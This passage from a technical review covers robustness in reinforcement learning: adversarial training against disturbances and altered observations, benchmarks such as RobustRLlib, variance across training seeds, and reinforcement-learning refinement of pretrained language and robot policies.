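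The opponent may also be too strong. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that the largest allowed disturbance is almost always the opponent's best choice, since it disrupts the system most. An untrained policy then faces the hardest conditions from the start. The paper gives the opponent a partly cooperative reward, so that it applies weaker disturbances at first and stronger ones as the policy improves. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) also makes the environment gradually harder, by restraining the opponent and adjusting the restraint during training.

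A policy that fails completely may have nothing to learn from. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) studied this problem in the cooking game Overcooked. They changed the starting kitchen, for example by leaving an onion or a dish on an empty counter. Agents could fail to earn any reward in the changed kitchens, so ordinary adversarial training could not improve them. Wang and Liu first used supervised learning to make the agent act in a changed kitchen much as it had in the original. They then continued reinforcement learning in a mixture of original and changed kitchens, and the resulting agents clearly outperformed those trained with existing methods.

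These precautions give the engineer more hyperparameters to tune. When Chen and colleagues combined Pinto's method with TRPO on a car-racing task, they updated the policy five times as often as the opponent, included a warm-up of 300,000 steps, and set a 50% probability that the opponent would apply no force. They needed none of these adjustments on Hopper. A method that improves model robustness can make training more sensitive to hyperparameters.

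A policy may gain some robustness without training against an opponent. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* describes a 2022 proof by Eysenbach and Levine that rewarding a policy for acting randomly, as SAC does, solves a class of robust reinforcement learning problems. According to the survey, such approaches help with mild uncertainty but don't usually prepare a policy for specific attacks.

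### An opponent that alters observations

An opponent can also change the policy's observations instead of acting on the robot. Zhang, Chen and colleagues formalized this case in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020). The true state s stays the same, but the policy receives an altered observation s̃ from a small set B(s) around s. Usually, B(s) allows each number in the observation to change by at most ε.

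Their defence smooths the policy. Suppose a robot's policy turns a motor forwards when a joint is at 10.0 degrees and backwards at 10.1. A tiny sensor error would then reverse the motor. To discourage this, training adds a penalty:

penalty = max D(π(·|s), π(·|s̃)), where the maximum is over all s̃ in B(s)

D measures how much the policy's action probabilities differ between the two observations. The penalty needs no second player, but it is computed separately at each time step and doesn't account for how small errors may build up over an episode. It also penalizes a harmless change of action as much as one that makes the robot fall.

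A follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), trains an opponent to alter the observations. The method, called ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), trains the opponent and the policy in turns, as Pinto's method does. The best policy against such an opponent may need to remember earlier observations, because the current one is unreliable. A version called ATLA-SA therefore combines the learned opponent with memory and the smoothing penalty.

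Training a second agent is expensive. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, avoid it by reusing ordinary training episodes. Their method, Advis, calculates how far the policy's outputs could move when observations change within B(s), and from this approximates the action probabilities of the policy under attack. It then reweights each episode by how likely the attacked policy would have been to take the same actions:

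estimated return under attack = average of (weight × return)

where the weight is the product, over all steps, of each action's probability under attack divided by its original probability. Suppose one episode returned 100 and has a weight of 0.5, and another returned 20 and has a weight of 1.5. The ordinary average is 60, and the estimate under attack is (50 + 30) / 2 = 40. Training can then raise this estimate, or reduce its distance from the ordinary return. The products can become extremely large or small over a long episode, so Advis works with short stretches of episodes and increases ε gradually.

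### Weak attackers make policies look robust

A policy trained against one opponent may still lose to another. Andam and colleagues tested each defence against 2,328 learned attackers, whereas earlier studies typically used 30 to 200. The attackers' training depended heavily on their hyperparameters, and the best settings for attacking one defence were mostly different from the best settings for attacking another. A researcher who reuses an attacker tuned against a different policy may therefore overestimate a defence because the attack is weak.

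The table shows scores without an attack and then under the most damaging type of attack.

| Training method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing penalty | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| ATLA | 5,401 → 343 | 3,261 → 869 | 6,132 → 222 |
| ATLA, opponent chooses a target action | 4,294 → 1,934 | 3,106 → 615 | 5,781 → 1,624 |
| Advis | 4,781 → 4,111 | 2,600 → 1,569 | 4,627 → 2,155 |

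On HalfCheetah, ATLA had the highest original score in the table and by far the lowest score under attack. Advis had the best worst-case score on all three bodies, but its original scores on Hopper and Walker2d were about a quarter below the highest in the table. The Walker2d results are noisy, with standard deviations of over 1,000 points for most methods under attack.

The comparison has some limits. Andam and colleagues trained each method with only three seeds and tested ATLA without the smoothing penalty that its inventors combined with it. They also chose each method's hyperparameters using the full set of attackers, so the reported scores are probably somewhat optimistic. The main table leaves out undefended PPO, which would have shown how much each defence helped.

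Averaging over attackers can hide the most important failures. In one comparison of five agents, one agent had a higher mean and median score than another, even though some attackers reduced its score almost to zero and the other agent's score never fell that far. Andam and colleagues recommend using the minimum or the conditional value at risk, here the average score against the most damaging attackers.

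### Large uncertainty sets and timid policies

Adding environments to U can never raise a policy's worst-case score, but it can change which policy has the highest one. Suppose a third invented policy, C, makes the robot creep along and scores 25 on any floor. With the three levels of friction above, B has the highest worst-case score, 65. If U also includes sheet ice, on which A scores 5 and B scores 20, C has the highest, although it scores far lower than B on every other floor.

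Mankowitz and colleagues introduced the soft-robust version partly because earlier robust agents had been too cautious. EPOpt, which trains mostly on the worst tenth of episodes, is another compromise between optimizing average performance and optimizing worst-case performance. The simplest way to reduce excess caution is to leave out of training the conditions in which nobody expects the robot to work, but that requires knowing where it will be used.

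### Comparing methods on the same shifts

Researchers have usually tested their robust methods on disturbances they chose themselves. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) built *Robust-Gymnasium*, a shared set of more than 60 tasks in which a program can disturb the observations, rewards, actions or environment. They treat random noise as the easy setting and disturbances chosen to hurt the policy as the hard one. They also offer a mode in which a large language model chooses the disturbances.

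The benchmark separates disturbances present only during testing from those present in both training and testing. The first setting is a zero-shot test of model robustness. A low score in the second could mean that the noise prevented learning or that the final policy can't cope with it. Testing the policy in the undisturbed environment would help tell these apart. Gu and colleagues found significant weaknesses in both standard and robust algorithms.

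RobustRLlib, the October 2026 library and benchmark from Chen and colleagues, compares more algorithms. Its main experiment covers 20 algorithms, 14 robust and six standard. It uses 220 test configurations, half for online algorithms, which train by interacting with the environment, and half for offline ones. Chen and colleagues train each algorithm with five seeds and rescale the scores within each task so that 0 is roughly the level of a random policy and 100 is a good reference score.

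The configurations fall into four levels of severity. On the walking bodies, for example, gravity changes by 10% at the mildest level and 40% at the strongest. Robust methods outscored standard ones by an average of 10.3 points at the mildest level and 5.1 points at the strongest. Both groups scored lower as the changes grew.

That comparison partly reflects which standard algorithm each robust method builds on. A method based on a strong algorithm will beat the average of six standard ones even if its robust component has no effect. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared each method with its base algorithm where they could.

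| Type of robust method | Gain over its own base algorithm | Gain over the average standard algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changes how the policy learns | +5.5 | +9.5 |
| Online, changes the training environment | +6.6 | +9.6 |
| Offline, changes how the policy learns | +3.8 | +2.9 |
| Offline, changes the training data | −0.1 | +7.6 |
| Offline, generates possible futures | +2.5 | +9.8 |

The online gains are smaller by this measure, but their 95% confidence intervals are entirely above zero. The offline results are weaker because two of the three offline figures in the middle column each come from a single method, and the interval for the third includes zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that a fixed dataset may contain too little information about the test conditions.

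Some of the mild tests were also close to the training conditions. DR-SAC, which combines SAC with domain randomization, trained on the walking bodies with gravity, body shape and motor strength between 0.9 and 1.1 times their normal values. The mildest tests used 0.9 and 1.1, the edges of that range, and the strongest used 0.6 and 1.4. For this method, only the tests above the mildest level measure extrapolation.

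### Stated targets and actual strengths

Each robust method is designed for a particular kind of change. To test whether each method does best on the change it targets, Chen and colleagues ran another 44 configurations, nearly all on Hopper. Among the online methods, DR-SAC did best when the dynamics changed, which it was designed for, and also when the robot's commands or sensor readings arrived late. ATLA-SA did best with altered observations, which it targets, and also with altered actions. The best offline method depended on the type of change.

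Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's stated target does not reliably predict where it will do best. The target is somewhat informative, since the two leading online methods did best on the changes they target. But Pinto's method also targets dynamics and did not do best on them, and each of the two leaders was also strong on a second kind of change that its stated target would not have suggested. Someone choosing a method should therefore test several on the changes that matter to them.

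ATLA-SA's lead can't be credited to the opponent alone. Following the settings in its original paper, it trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for PPO, and its network had a memory, which PPO's lacked.

### Several changes at once

Real robots face several changes at once. Chen and colleagues tested their strongest online method, ATLA-SA, and their strongest offline method, RORL, under combined changes on Hopper and on Pusher, a task for a simulated arm. Both methods' scores fell below half of their original values, and the combined changes lowered scores more than any single change did.

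Changes in dynamics caused the largest individual losses on both tasks. On Hopper, delays of only 8 to 16 milliseconds caused the next largest loss, about two thirds of the score, because a hopping body that reacts late falls over. On Pusher, moving the goal 25 centimetres diagonally reduced the score by about a quarter.

The settings for Pusher came from the randomization that Peng and colleagues had used to train their robot arm. Joint resistance ranged from 0.02 to 1,800 times Pusher's normal values, and the masses of the arm's parts from 0.03 to 32 times. It isn't clear how well any policy could do under the most extreme of these changes. A policy trained on the combined conditions would have provided a reference. The Hopper changes were milder, and most physical properties stayed within about 20% of normal, so the drop in performance on Hopper is better evidence of fragility.

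### A high score outside the safety limit

Return leaves out any danger that the reward doesn't measure. In another experiment, a simulated robot arm had to open a drawer without straining its joints. Chen and colleagues gave each episode a safety budget and counted the episodes in which the total cost of exceeding the joint limits stayed below it. They tested the arm with friction, masses, delays and other properties outside the training ranges.

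PPO with domain randomization matched the 99.6% success rate of SPiDR, a method that also trains under a safety constraint. But none of PPO's episodes stayed within the safety budget, compared with 84% of SPiDR's. The ordinary PPO objective doesn't penalize breaking the joint limits, so the policy wasn't trained to stay within them. SPiDR adds a penalty that grows as the predictions of simulators with different physical properties diverge.

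This experiment used three seeds per method. Even so, a difference between 0% and 84% is too large to blame on luck. A similar problem appeared with the humanoid robot G1, where the two policies with the highest scores stayed upright in only about a quarter of episodes when their actions were delayed. (Chen and colleagues also tested a pretrained robot policy that works from camera images.)

### Can adversarial training make a policy less robust?

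Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, argues that defending a policy against tiny, carefully calculated changes can make it more vulnerable to ordinary ones. The experiments used Atari networks and six simple changes to the screen: brightness and contrast, blur, rotation, shifting, a change of perspective, and compression artifacts. Korkmaz measured the damage as

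impact = (original score − score after the change) / (original score − lowest possible score)

so that 0 means no loss and 1 means total collapse.

Ordinary networks were fragile under these simple changes. In Bank Heist, rotating the screen by 1.4 degrees had an impact of 0.997, and shifting it by one pixel in each direction had an impact of 0.985. Neither change requires access to the network, but each did as much harm as a calculated attack that does require it, which had an impact of 0.982.

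Korkmaz then tested two kinds of adversarially trained network, one using the smoothing approach of Zhang, Chen and colleagues, adapted to DQN, and the other using the related method RADIAL. The main evidence comes from varying the strength of the changes. Adding a constant between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel made the adversarially trained policy's performance collapse almost completely but hardly affected the ordinary policy. Korkmaz reports the same pattern across a wide range of settings for contrast, rotation and compression artifacts.

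A second comparison, on Bank Heist and Pong, is less clear. Nearly every network collapsed, however it had been trained, because the changes were already known to defeat ordinary networks. The ordinary networks scored so low that the comparison could hardly show whether adversarial training made things worse. In one case it helped, as blur had an impact of 0.983 on the ordinary Bank Heist network and only 0.003 on the smoothed one.

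Korkmaz's explanation is that calculated attacks mostly add fine detail to an image, whereas a change in brightness affects broad areas, so training against fine detail may leave a network more exposed to broad changes. The result for blur fits this explanation, since blur also acts on fine detail. But compression artifacts affect fine detail too, and the smoothed networks collapsed under them.

One could reply that these defences were never meant to handle such changes. They limit how much each pixel may change, and shifting the image by one pixel can turn a black pixel white, a change far beyond any small limit. This explains why the training might not help with shifts and rotations, but not why the trained networks did worse than ordinary ones when the brightness changed.

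In simulated robots, protection against one disturbance can carry over to another. Pinto and colleagues found that training against an opponent made policies more tolerant of changes in friction and mass. In RobustRLlib, ATLA-SA did best with altered actions even though it had trained against altered observations. However, these policies mostly received a short list of sensor readings rather than pixels, so the results don't contradict Korkmaz's finding about images. The benefit can also be small. In the relay test by Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, PPO agents trained against disturbed observations failed only slightly less often than ordinary ones.

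The objection is therefore strongest against treating a defence against small pixel changes as evidence of general robustness. An engineer who expects the lighting to change has to include lighting changes in the uncertainty set, then compare the defended policy with an ordinary one under new lighting before choosing one.

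## Testing training and trained policies together

To measure training robustness and model robustness together, a researcher trains several policies, changing only the random seed between runs, then freezes them and scores each one in the original environment and in every variation of it.

### One row for each run

Here are invented results for four runs of one procedure:

| | Original environment | After a change | Share of score kept |
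|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| Run 2 | 98 | 40 | 41% |
| Run 3 | 102 | 30 | 29% |
| Run 4 | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Average | 80 | 45.75 | 57% |

None of the four policies matches the average pattern of scoring 80 and losing a little under half of that after the change. Only run 1 produced a policy that works in both environments. Runs 2 and 3 produced fragile policies, and run 4 was a training failure.

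If the researcher reported only the share of its score that each policy kept, run 4 would look like the second most robust, after run 1, although it never learned the task. An engineer who kept the policy with the best training score would choose run 3, whose score drops the most.

Setting a pass mark in advance separates the two problems. With a pass mark of 80, three of the four runs learned the task, and one of those three policies still passed after the change. Three policies are too few to estimate the pass rate well, since one success in three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

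The extra testing takes little compute compared with training. Running each of 20 policies for 20 episodes of 1,000 steps in each of ten variations takes 4 million steps. One PPO training run in Tanaka and Mahmood's experiments took 10 million.

### Policies that match until something changes

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied the same problem in supervised learning. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well under the training conditions. To detect this, they retrain a model with new seeds, check that the resulting models perform equally well on ordinary test data, and then give them all a harder test.

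Researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, with different random seeds. On ordinary images, accuracy averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, it averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. The seed explains only a small part of the drop in accuracy, because the average fell by 56 points.

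Comparing copies can help identify the cause of a failure. Identically trained models should share the same defect if the training data reward a misleading cue, but their defects should differ if the data leave several solutions equally good. In the invented table, run 1 copes with the change, so the procedure can produce a robust policy but doesn't do so consistently. If every policy had failed in the same way, the training environment would be the first thing to change.

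Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, ran a similar test on policies for a simulated taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They trained 100 networks to imitate the same expert, changing only the seed. They then compared the policies using model checking, which works out every state a policy can reach and how likely each one is, rather than sampling episodes. 82 of the policies behaved identically and always finished the five jobs. The other 18 did not always finish.

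Gross and colleagues tested five of the 82 policies on tasks with more jobs. With seven jobs, the policies' chances of finishing were 0%, 100%, 0%, 18% and 94%. The number of completed jobs is one of the network's inputs, so a longer task probably produced input values that did not occur in training. A majority vote among the five policies always finished seven jobs but never eight.

These policies learned by imitation from a fixed dataset. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each run collects its own data, so policies can also diverge because their data differ, as they did in the relay experiment by Lan, Zhang and Hsieh.

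### What one more update can do

Unstable training and fragile policies could have a common cause if policies are close to failure. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) measured how close policies are to failure by making small changes to their weights. They used 600 policies saved at different stages of training with PPO, SAC and TD3 (an improved version of DDPG). They updated each policy 1,000 times, always starting from the saved weights and using different data, and measured the return after each update.

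They summarised the failures with the *left-tail probability*:

left-tail probability = P(0 ≤ return after one update < ½ × most common return)

If most of 1,000 updated copies of a policy return about 4,000 but 80 return less than 2,000, the probability that an update loses more than half the usual return is 8%. Policies with similar average returns differed widely on this measure, and for some the probability was roughly 10%.

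The failing copies usually earned reward at the same rate as the successful ones until a sudden misstep made the body fall or get stuck. On Hopper, one policy had a fast, curved gait that often failed after an update, while another with a similar return hopped upright and was stable.

Rahn and colleagues also developed a method to make an existing policy more stable. Before accepting an update, the method simulates further updates to the new policy and rejects the original update if the worst resulting returns are too low. After 40 TD3 updates, the method had reduced the left-tail probability more than ordinary training had. It needs many test episodes for each update.

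These results are directly relevant to training robustness because stopping a run one update later could produce a much worse policy. Rahn and colleagues suggest that such policies may also be sensitive to small changes in the environment, which is plausible for a gait that is already close to falling. They did not test this, since they changed the weights and kept the environment the same.

Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, provide part of the missing link. They consider a policy whose return stays constant under any weight change up to size E. According to their proposition, its return also stays constant when something disturbs its actions by up to Δ, where

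Δ ≤ ‖J‖ × E + a term of order E²

and J measures how strongly the actions respond to the weights. The formula puts an upper limit on Δ but no lower one, so an engineer can't use it to guarantee that a given disturbance is safe. Lee and Yoon extend the argument to changed dynamics only informally.

Their experiments support the idea more directly. They modified PPO to find the small weight change that would reduce the return most, and then to improve the policy at the changed weights. In a navigation task, ordinary PPO took the shortest path through a narrow gap between obstacles, while the modified version kept a safer distance. The modified version also did better than ordinary PPO on simulated bodies when actions or dynamics changed.

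Other evidence suggests that sensitivity only partly explains unreliable training. In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021), replacing a growing share of good walking policies' actions with random ones reduced the return gradually, so a sensitive environment did not seem to explain the large differences between runs. However, Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) show in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* that in some tasks the return varies so erratically with the weights that training has no gradient to follow, and they attribute some training failures to this.

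Trying to reduce the sensitivity during training succeeds on some tasks but increases it on others. *Moments Matter* (Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) changes PPO so that it predicts a distribution of returns and penalizes distributions with extreme tails. The table shows the standard deviation of returns after one update, averaged over ten seeds.

| | Ordinary PPO | PPO with the tail penalty |
|---|---|---|
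| Ant | 106 | 77 |
| Hopper | 234 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 196 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 413 |

Jabs and colleagues suggest that the penalty helps where PPO's value estimates track its actual returns poorly. The HalfCheetah result fits this explanation, since estimates and returns were most closely related there. But the relationship was about equally strong on Ant and Hopper, even though the spread fell by 27% on one and 75% on the other. Jabs and colleagues did not test the policies in changed environments, so it is unknown whether the penalty makes the policies more robust.

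### Settings and transfer between simulators

The choice of algorithm and hyperparameters can also affect how well a policy transfers. In *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters*, Kong, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained 9,600 policies in one of two physics simulators, MuJoCo or PyBullet, and tested each policy in the other. They used four tasks and four algorithms. For each combination of task, algorithm and training simulator, they tried 100 hyperparameter settings with three seeds each.

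They define the performance gap as the return in the training simulator minus the return in the other one, and give this bound:

gap ≤ L × ‖ω_S − ω_T‖ + ε

Here ω_S and ω_T are the physical properties of the two simulators, L is the policy's sensitivity to those properties, and ε measures how far the policy falls short of the best one in the training simulator. If L is 50 and the properties differ by 2, the first term allows a gap of 100.

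The bound assumes that the return changes smoothly with the physics, at a rate of at most L. Under that assumption, the first term is already a bound, and ε only loosens it. The assumption is doubtful for walking robots, because a slight change in friction can turn a step into a fall. Kong and colleagues also approximate L by the rate of change at the training simulator's properties, which is reliable only for small differences. MuJoCo and PyBullet calculate contact forces by different methods, which is hard to express as a distance between two lists of numbers.

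To find out which settings mattered, they used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs. Suppose a baseline setting has a gap of 100. Changing the learning rate alone reduces it to 60, changing the discount factor alone reduces it to 80, and changing both reduces it to 20. The learning rate lowers the gap by 40 if it changes first and by 60 if it changes second, so its share is the average, 50. The discount factor's share is 30, and the two shares add up to the total reduction of 80.

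Higher learning rates and lower discount factors generally went with smaller gaps. For SAC, the discount factor had the largest effect and the learning rate the third-largest. A2C was the least sensitive to its settings. For DDPG, the learning rate and discount factor interacted strongly. High learning rates with low discount factors gave gaps near zero, while low learning rates with high discount factors gave gaps above 400.

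Kong and colleagues then used the fitted model to predict the best and worst settings, and compared these predictions with the closest settings they had run. The settings closest to the predicted best, for A2C, had an average gap of −133, meaning the policies scored higher in the new simulator. Those closest to the predicted worst, for SAC, had an average gap of 1,224, so the model predicted the direction well.

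However, this method of selection would rank run 4 in the invented table above run 1, because run 4 has a gap of only two points. This is a concern with the recommended settings because a discount factor of 0.8 gives little weight to rewards more than about five steps ahead, and each policy trained for only 100,000 steps. The SAC settings had a gap of 5,175 on HalfCheetah, which suggests that the policy had learned to run well before it moved to the other simulator. Kong and colleagues list the gaps of the selected settings without the returns, so an engineer can't tell whether the A2C policies transferred well or had learned little.

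### Does training for robustness make runs less consistent?

Varied training might make policies more robust but also cause more runs to fail. Zhao and colleagues trained 12 PPO policies per condition on Walker2d, with and without several kinds of variation, and tested them with and without variation. In the table, "varied" tests had the same kind and amount of variation as the varied training.

| Kind of variation | Original test, trained without | Original test, trained with | Varied test, trained without | Varied test, trained with |
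|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 3,724 ± 321 | 3,683 ± 416 | 2,522 ± 593 | 3,036 ± 576 |
| Action noise | 3,679 ± 356 | 3,597 ± 406 | 2,096 ± 570 | 3,044 ± 526 |
| Physics changing at every step | 3,756 ± 342 | 3,762 ± 415 | 3,134 ± 466 | 3,225 ± 450 |
| Physics changing between episodes | 3,725 ± 344 | 3,418 ± 549 | 3,229 ± 409 | 2,985 ± 486 |

Training with sensor or action noise clearly helped when the test had the same noise. All four kinds of variation widened the spread in the original environment, but with 12 policies in each group, even the largest increase could be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues found across their five tasks that noise, especially sensor noise, could make training more likely to fail.

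Packer and colleagues observed the opposite. In most of their experiments, training looked more stable in varied environments, and returns often varied less across five runs, possibly because variety prevents a policy from settling on a peculiar solution. But they measured each group's returns in its own training environment, and returns can also bunch together because a harder environment keeps them all low. Scoring every policy in the same set of environments would distinguish between these explanations.

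The instability of two-player learning is a reason to expect more failed runs in adversarial training. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a conflict in practice between robustness and the ordinary score, though the two are compatible in theory. This trade-off concerns the level of the scores and does not show how much they vary across seeds.

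A comparison that leaves out failed runs can be misleading. If a new method makes half the runs fail, and the policies from the remaining runs happen to be the robust ones, the method will seem to have improved robustness when it has only removed the weaker policies. Researchers can avoid this by also reporting how many runs, out of all those started, produced a policy that passes in both environments.

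### Do reliable procedures produce robust policies?

The evidence doesn't show that robust training produces robust policies. Chan and colleagues trained 30 policies per task with each of five algorithms. SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every measure taken during training, but the finished policies of both algorithms were relatively unreliable from one episode to the next. These policies were tested in the original environment, so consistent training did not guarantee consistent behaviour even there.

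Zhao and colleagues compared seven variants of PPO on five tasks with four kinds of test. The variants with higher training returns usually did worse under noise or changed physics, and the correlation was negative in 18 of the 20 combinations of task and test. But with only seven variants, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.75 to be statistically significant, and only three correlations were. The study also compared how high training returns were, not how consistent they were across seeds.

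The field lacks data from many runs of many training procedures, with the policy from each run tested in many variations of its environment. Tanaka and Mahmood trained 100 policies per task but scored them only in the original environment, while the HackAtari study tested few policies per algorithm in many variations. Researchers could fill part of this gap with little computation by testing policies they have already saved.

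### What to report

*Let's Play Again* (2019) distinguishes variability between training runs from the variability of a single trained agent. Researchers who claim robustness should likewise specify whether they mean the training procedure, one trained policy, or both.

| Claim | What the report must state |
|---|---|
| The procedure trains reliably | The number of runs, what varied between them, the amount of tuning, every run's original score or the spread, and the number of failures with the definition used |
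| This policy is robust | Its score in the original environment and in each variation, the size of each change, scores for random play and a reference, and how many policies the researchers chose it from |
| The procedure produces robust policies | Every run's score in every environment, including the failed runs, and which variations the training included |
| A new method improves robustness | All of the above for the new method and an ordinary version with equal training and tuning |

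Chan and colleagues also recommend reporting the length of training and the number of episodes per evaluation, and examining each environment separately. For example, in their tests SAC's scores varied less across runs than those of other algorithms on most tasks, but slightly more on HalfCheetah.

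## Testing pretrained policies refined by reinforcement learning

Most of the policies described so far started from random weights. Reinforcement learning can also start from a large pretrained model that already does the task some of the time. Training then seems less likely to collapse, provided the starting model is good enough, but the finished policies still lose performance when their tools, cameras or surroundings change.

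### How reinforcement learning refines a pretrained model

A language model learns from a very large collection of writing to predict the next piece of text. When it serves as a policy, its observation is the text so far and its action is the next piece of text, which may be part of an answer or of a command to a tool such as a search engine. The reward often comes from an automatic check, for example 1 if the answer to a maths problem is correct and 0 if it isn't.

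A *vision-language-action policy* receives camera images and a written instruction, and outputs movements for a robot. Most of these policies learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, without a reward. Some researchers then refine them with reinforcement learning. Only tests of the refined policies give direct evidence about whether reinforcement learning makes a policy fragile.

Many of the language-model studies use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model attempts each task several times and training compares the attempts:

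advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so training makes the two successful attempts more likely and the other six less likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that task. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts will fail all eight about 43% of the time, and one that succeeds in 1% will do so about 92% of the time. How much a model can learn from reinforcement learning therefore depends on what it could already do.

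Pretraining also makes the original environment harder to define. Researchers know which tasks the model trained on during reinforcement learning, but the pretraining data may have included situations much like those in the test. A good score in a changed environment could come from either stage, so researchers need to test the model both before and after reinforcement learning.

Training large models is expensive, and most of the studies below that repeat their runs do only three of each, which is too few to rule out occasional failures.

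### Noise from testing and noise from training

A language model's score can vary widely even when its weights are fixed. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, gave nine models the same maths tests 20 times, changing only the random seed used to sample answers. Scores varied by up to 15 percentage points on AIME'24, a 30-problem competition in which each problem is worth 3.3 points. Moving a model to different computers changed its score by up to 8 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten test runs on small benchmarks. They also retested the Open-RS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10–15% from reinforcement learning, and found no significant improvement over the starting model.

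Those seeds affect only the test. Studies that repeat the training have found smaller differences in average accuracy. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) gives averages of 50.2%, 50.2% and 49.5% over six maths benchmarks for three GRPO runs. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), the standard deviation across three runs was about half a point. A modified algorithm called VEPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.4 points with every seed, a large enough gap for three runs to be convincing.

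The shared starting point probably explains part of this consistency. *WinDOM* (2026) describes three GRPO runs that trained a model to locate items on a computer screen. All three started from identical weights, so the seed affected only the choice and order of prompts and the randomness in the model's attempts. Accuracy differed by less than one point between runs on each of three tests.

A smaller difference between methods can still depend on the seed. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant, Cue-GRPO, on AIME problems. With 256 attempts per problem, Cue-GRPO solved more problems than GRPO on all three seeds, by 2.3 to 4.4 points. With one attempt, it led by 1.0 point on one seed and trailed by 0.1 and 0.5 points on the others. The main experiment used the seed that favoured Cue-GRPO most on both measures.

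### An effect that changed sign between seeds

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained the language model Qwen3-8B to decide when an assistant should speak or stay silent in a group conversation. The model writes out its reasoning first, and they wanted to know whether the decision depended on that reasoning. One training objective rewarded only correct decisions, while the other added a bonus when cutting the reasoning short would have changed the decision.

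To measure dependence afterwards, they either cut the reasoning off halfway or replaced it with neutral filler, and counted how often the decision changed. Before reinforcement learning, the filler changed 40.3% of decisions and the cut changed 27.7%. The difference, 0.126, estimates how much the content of the reasoning mattered. They then trained three policies with each objective:

| Objective | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
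|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
| Correct decisions plus bonus | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

All six values were statistically significant when tested across the evaluation examples, but each test covers only one trained policy. The second pair of runs alone suggests that the bonus raised dependence by 0.18, while the third pair suggests that it lowered dependence by about 0.05. Mendi and Bent therefore argue that a comparison of objectives should treat each training run, rather than each example, as one observation.

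Dependence changed sign because the first objective placed no value on it, so training could produce policies that differed in dependence without any loss of reward. These policies resemble the underspecified image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues studied. *QLPO* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Over three GRPO runs, average accuracy was 68.7% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, but the standard deviation of response length was about 12% of its average. Controlling a property during training doesn't necessarily make it consistent across runs. A length-aware method in the same experiment shortened responses by 27% but left the relative spread in length almost unchanged.

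### The starting model and the settings

Changing the starting model can matter more than changing the seed. In *WinDOM*, the consistent runs began from a model first trained on labelled examples of the task. When GRPO started directly from the 2-billion-parameter base model, most early attempts had the wrong format, and accuracy never exceeded 30% on the original task. Starting from a late checkpoint, after too much supervised training, also caused problems that more GRPO steps did not fix.

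Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the benefit of reinforcement learning differed between starting models. One was a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on solutions written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Only one of its nine versions refined by reinforcement learning improved robustly across benchmarks. Three refined versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had not been trained on those solutions, scored between 77% and 79% on a set of 500 maths problems, up from 64% before refinement. The first model had less room to improve because it already scored 85% on that set, and the developers of the refined versions also used different algorithms and data.

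An earlier training stage can affect how much the results of a later stage depend on the random seed. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five training sequences on three base models with three seeds each. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers generally made results less dependent on the seed. It also reduced seed dependence in a later GRPO stage, but only for some combinations of base model and measure.

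Settings matter for robots too. Yu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Action Residuals*, freeze an imitation-trained policy and use SAC to train a small network that adjusts the policy's internal summary of what it sees:

adjusted summary = original summary + λ × correction

On a simulated assembly task, the final success rate was 98% with λ = 0.2. It was 86% with λ = 0.1, which limited how far the policy could change, and 74% with λ = 0.5, which allowed corrections that the frozen policy could not handle reliably. Starting from a working policy gives less protection if reinforcement learning can move far from it.

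Unreliable tools can also disrupt training. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which tools failed at random while a 3-billion-parameter model was training but always worked during the test. Failure rates of up to 5% made little difference, while 10% clearly reduced the final score. The longer the task, the more likely it is that some tool call fails. At a 10% failure rate, an agent that makes ten calls has a 65% chance of at least one failure, so it gets few successful attempts without tool failures to learn from.

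### Language-model agents with altered tools

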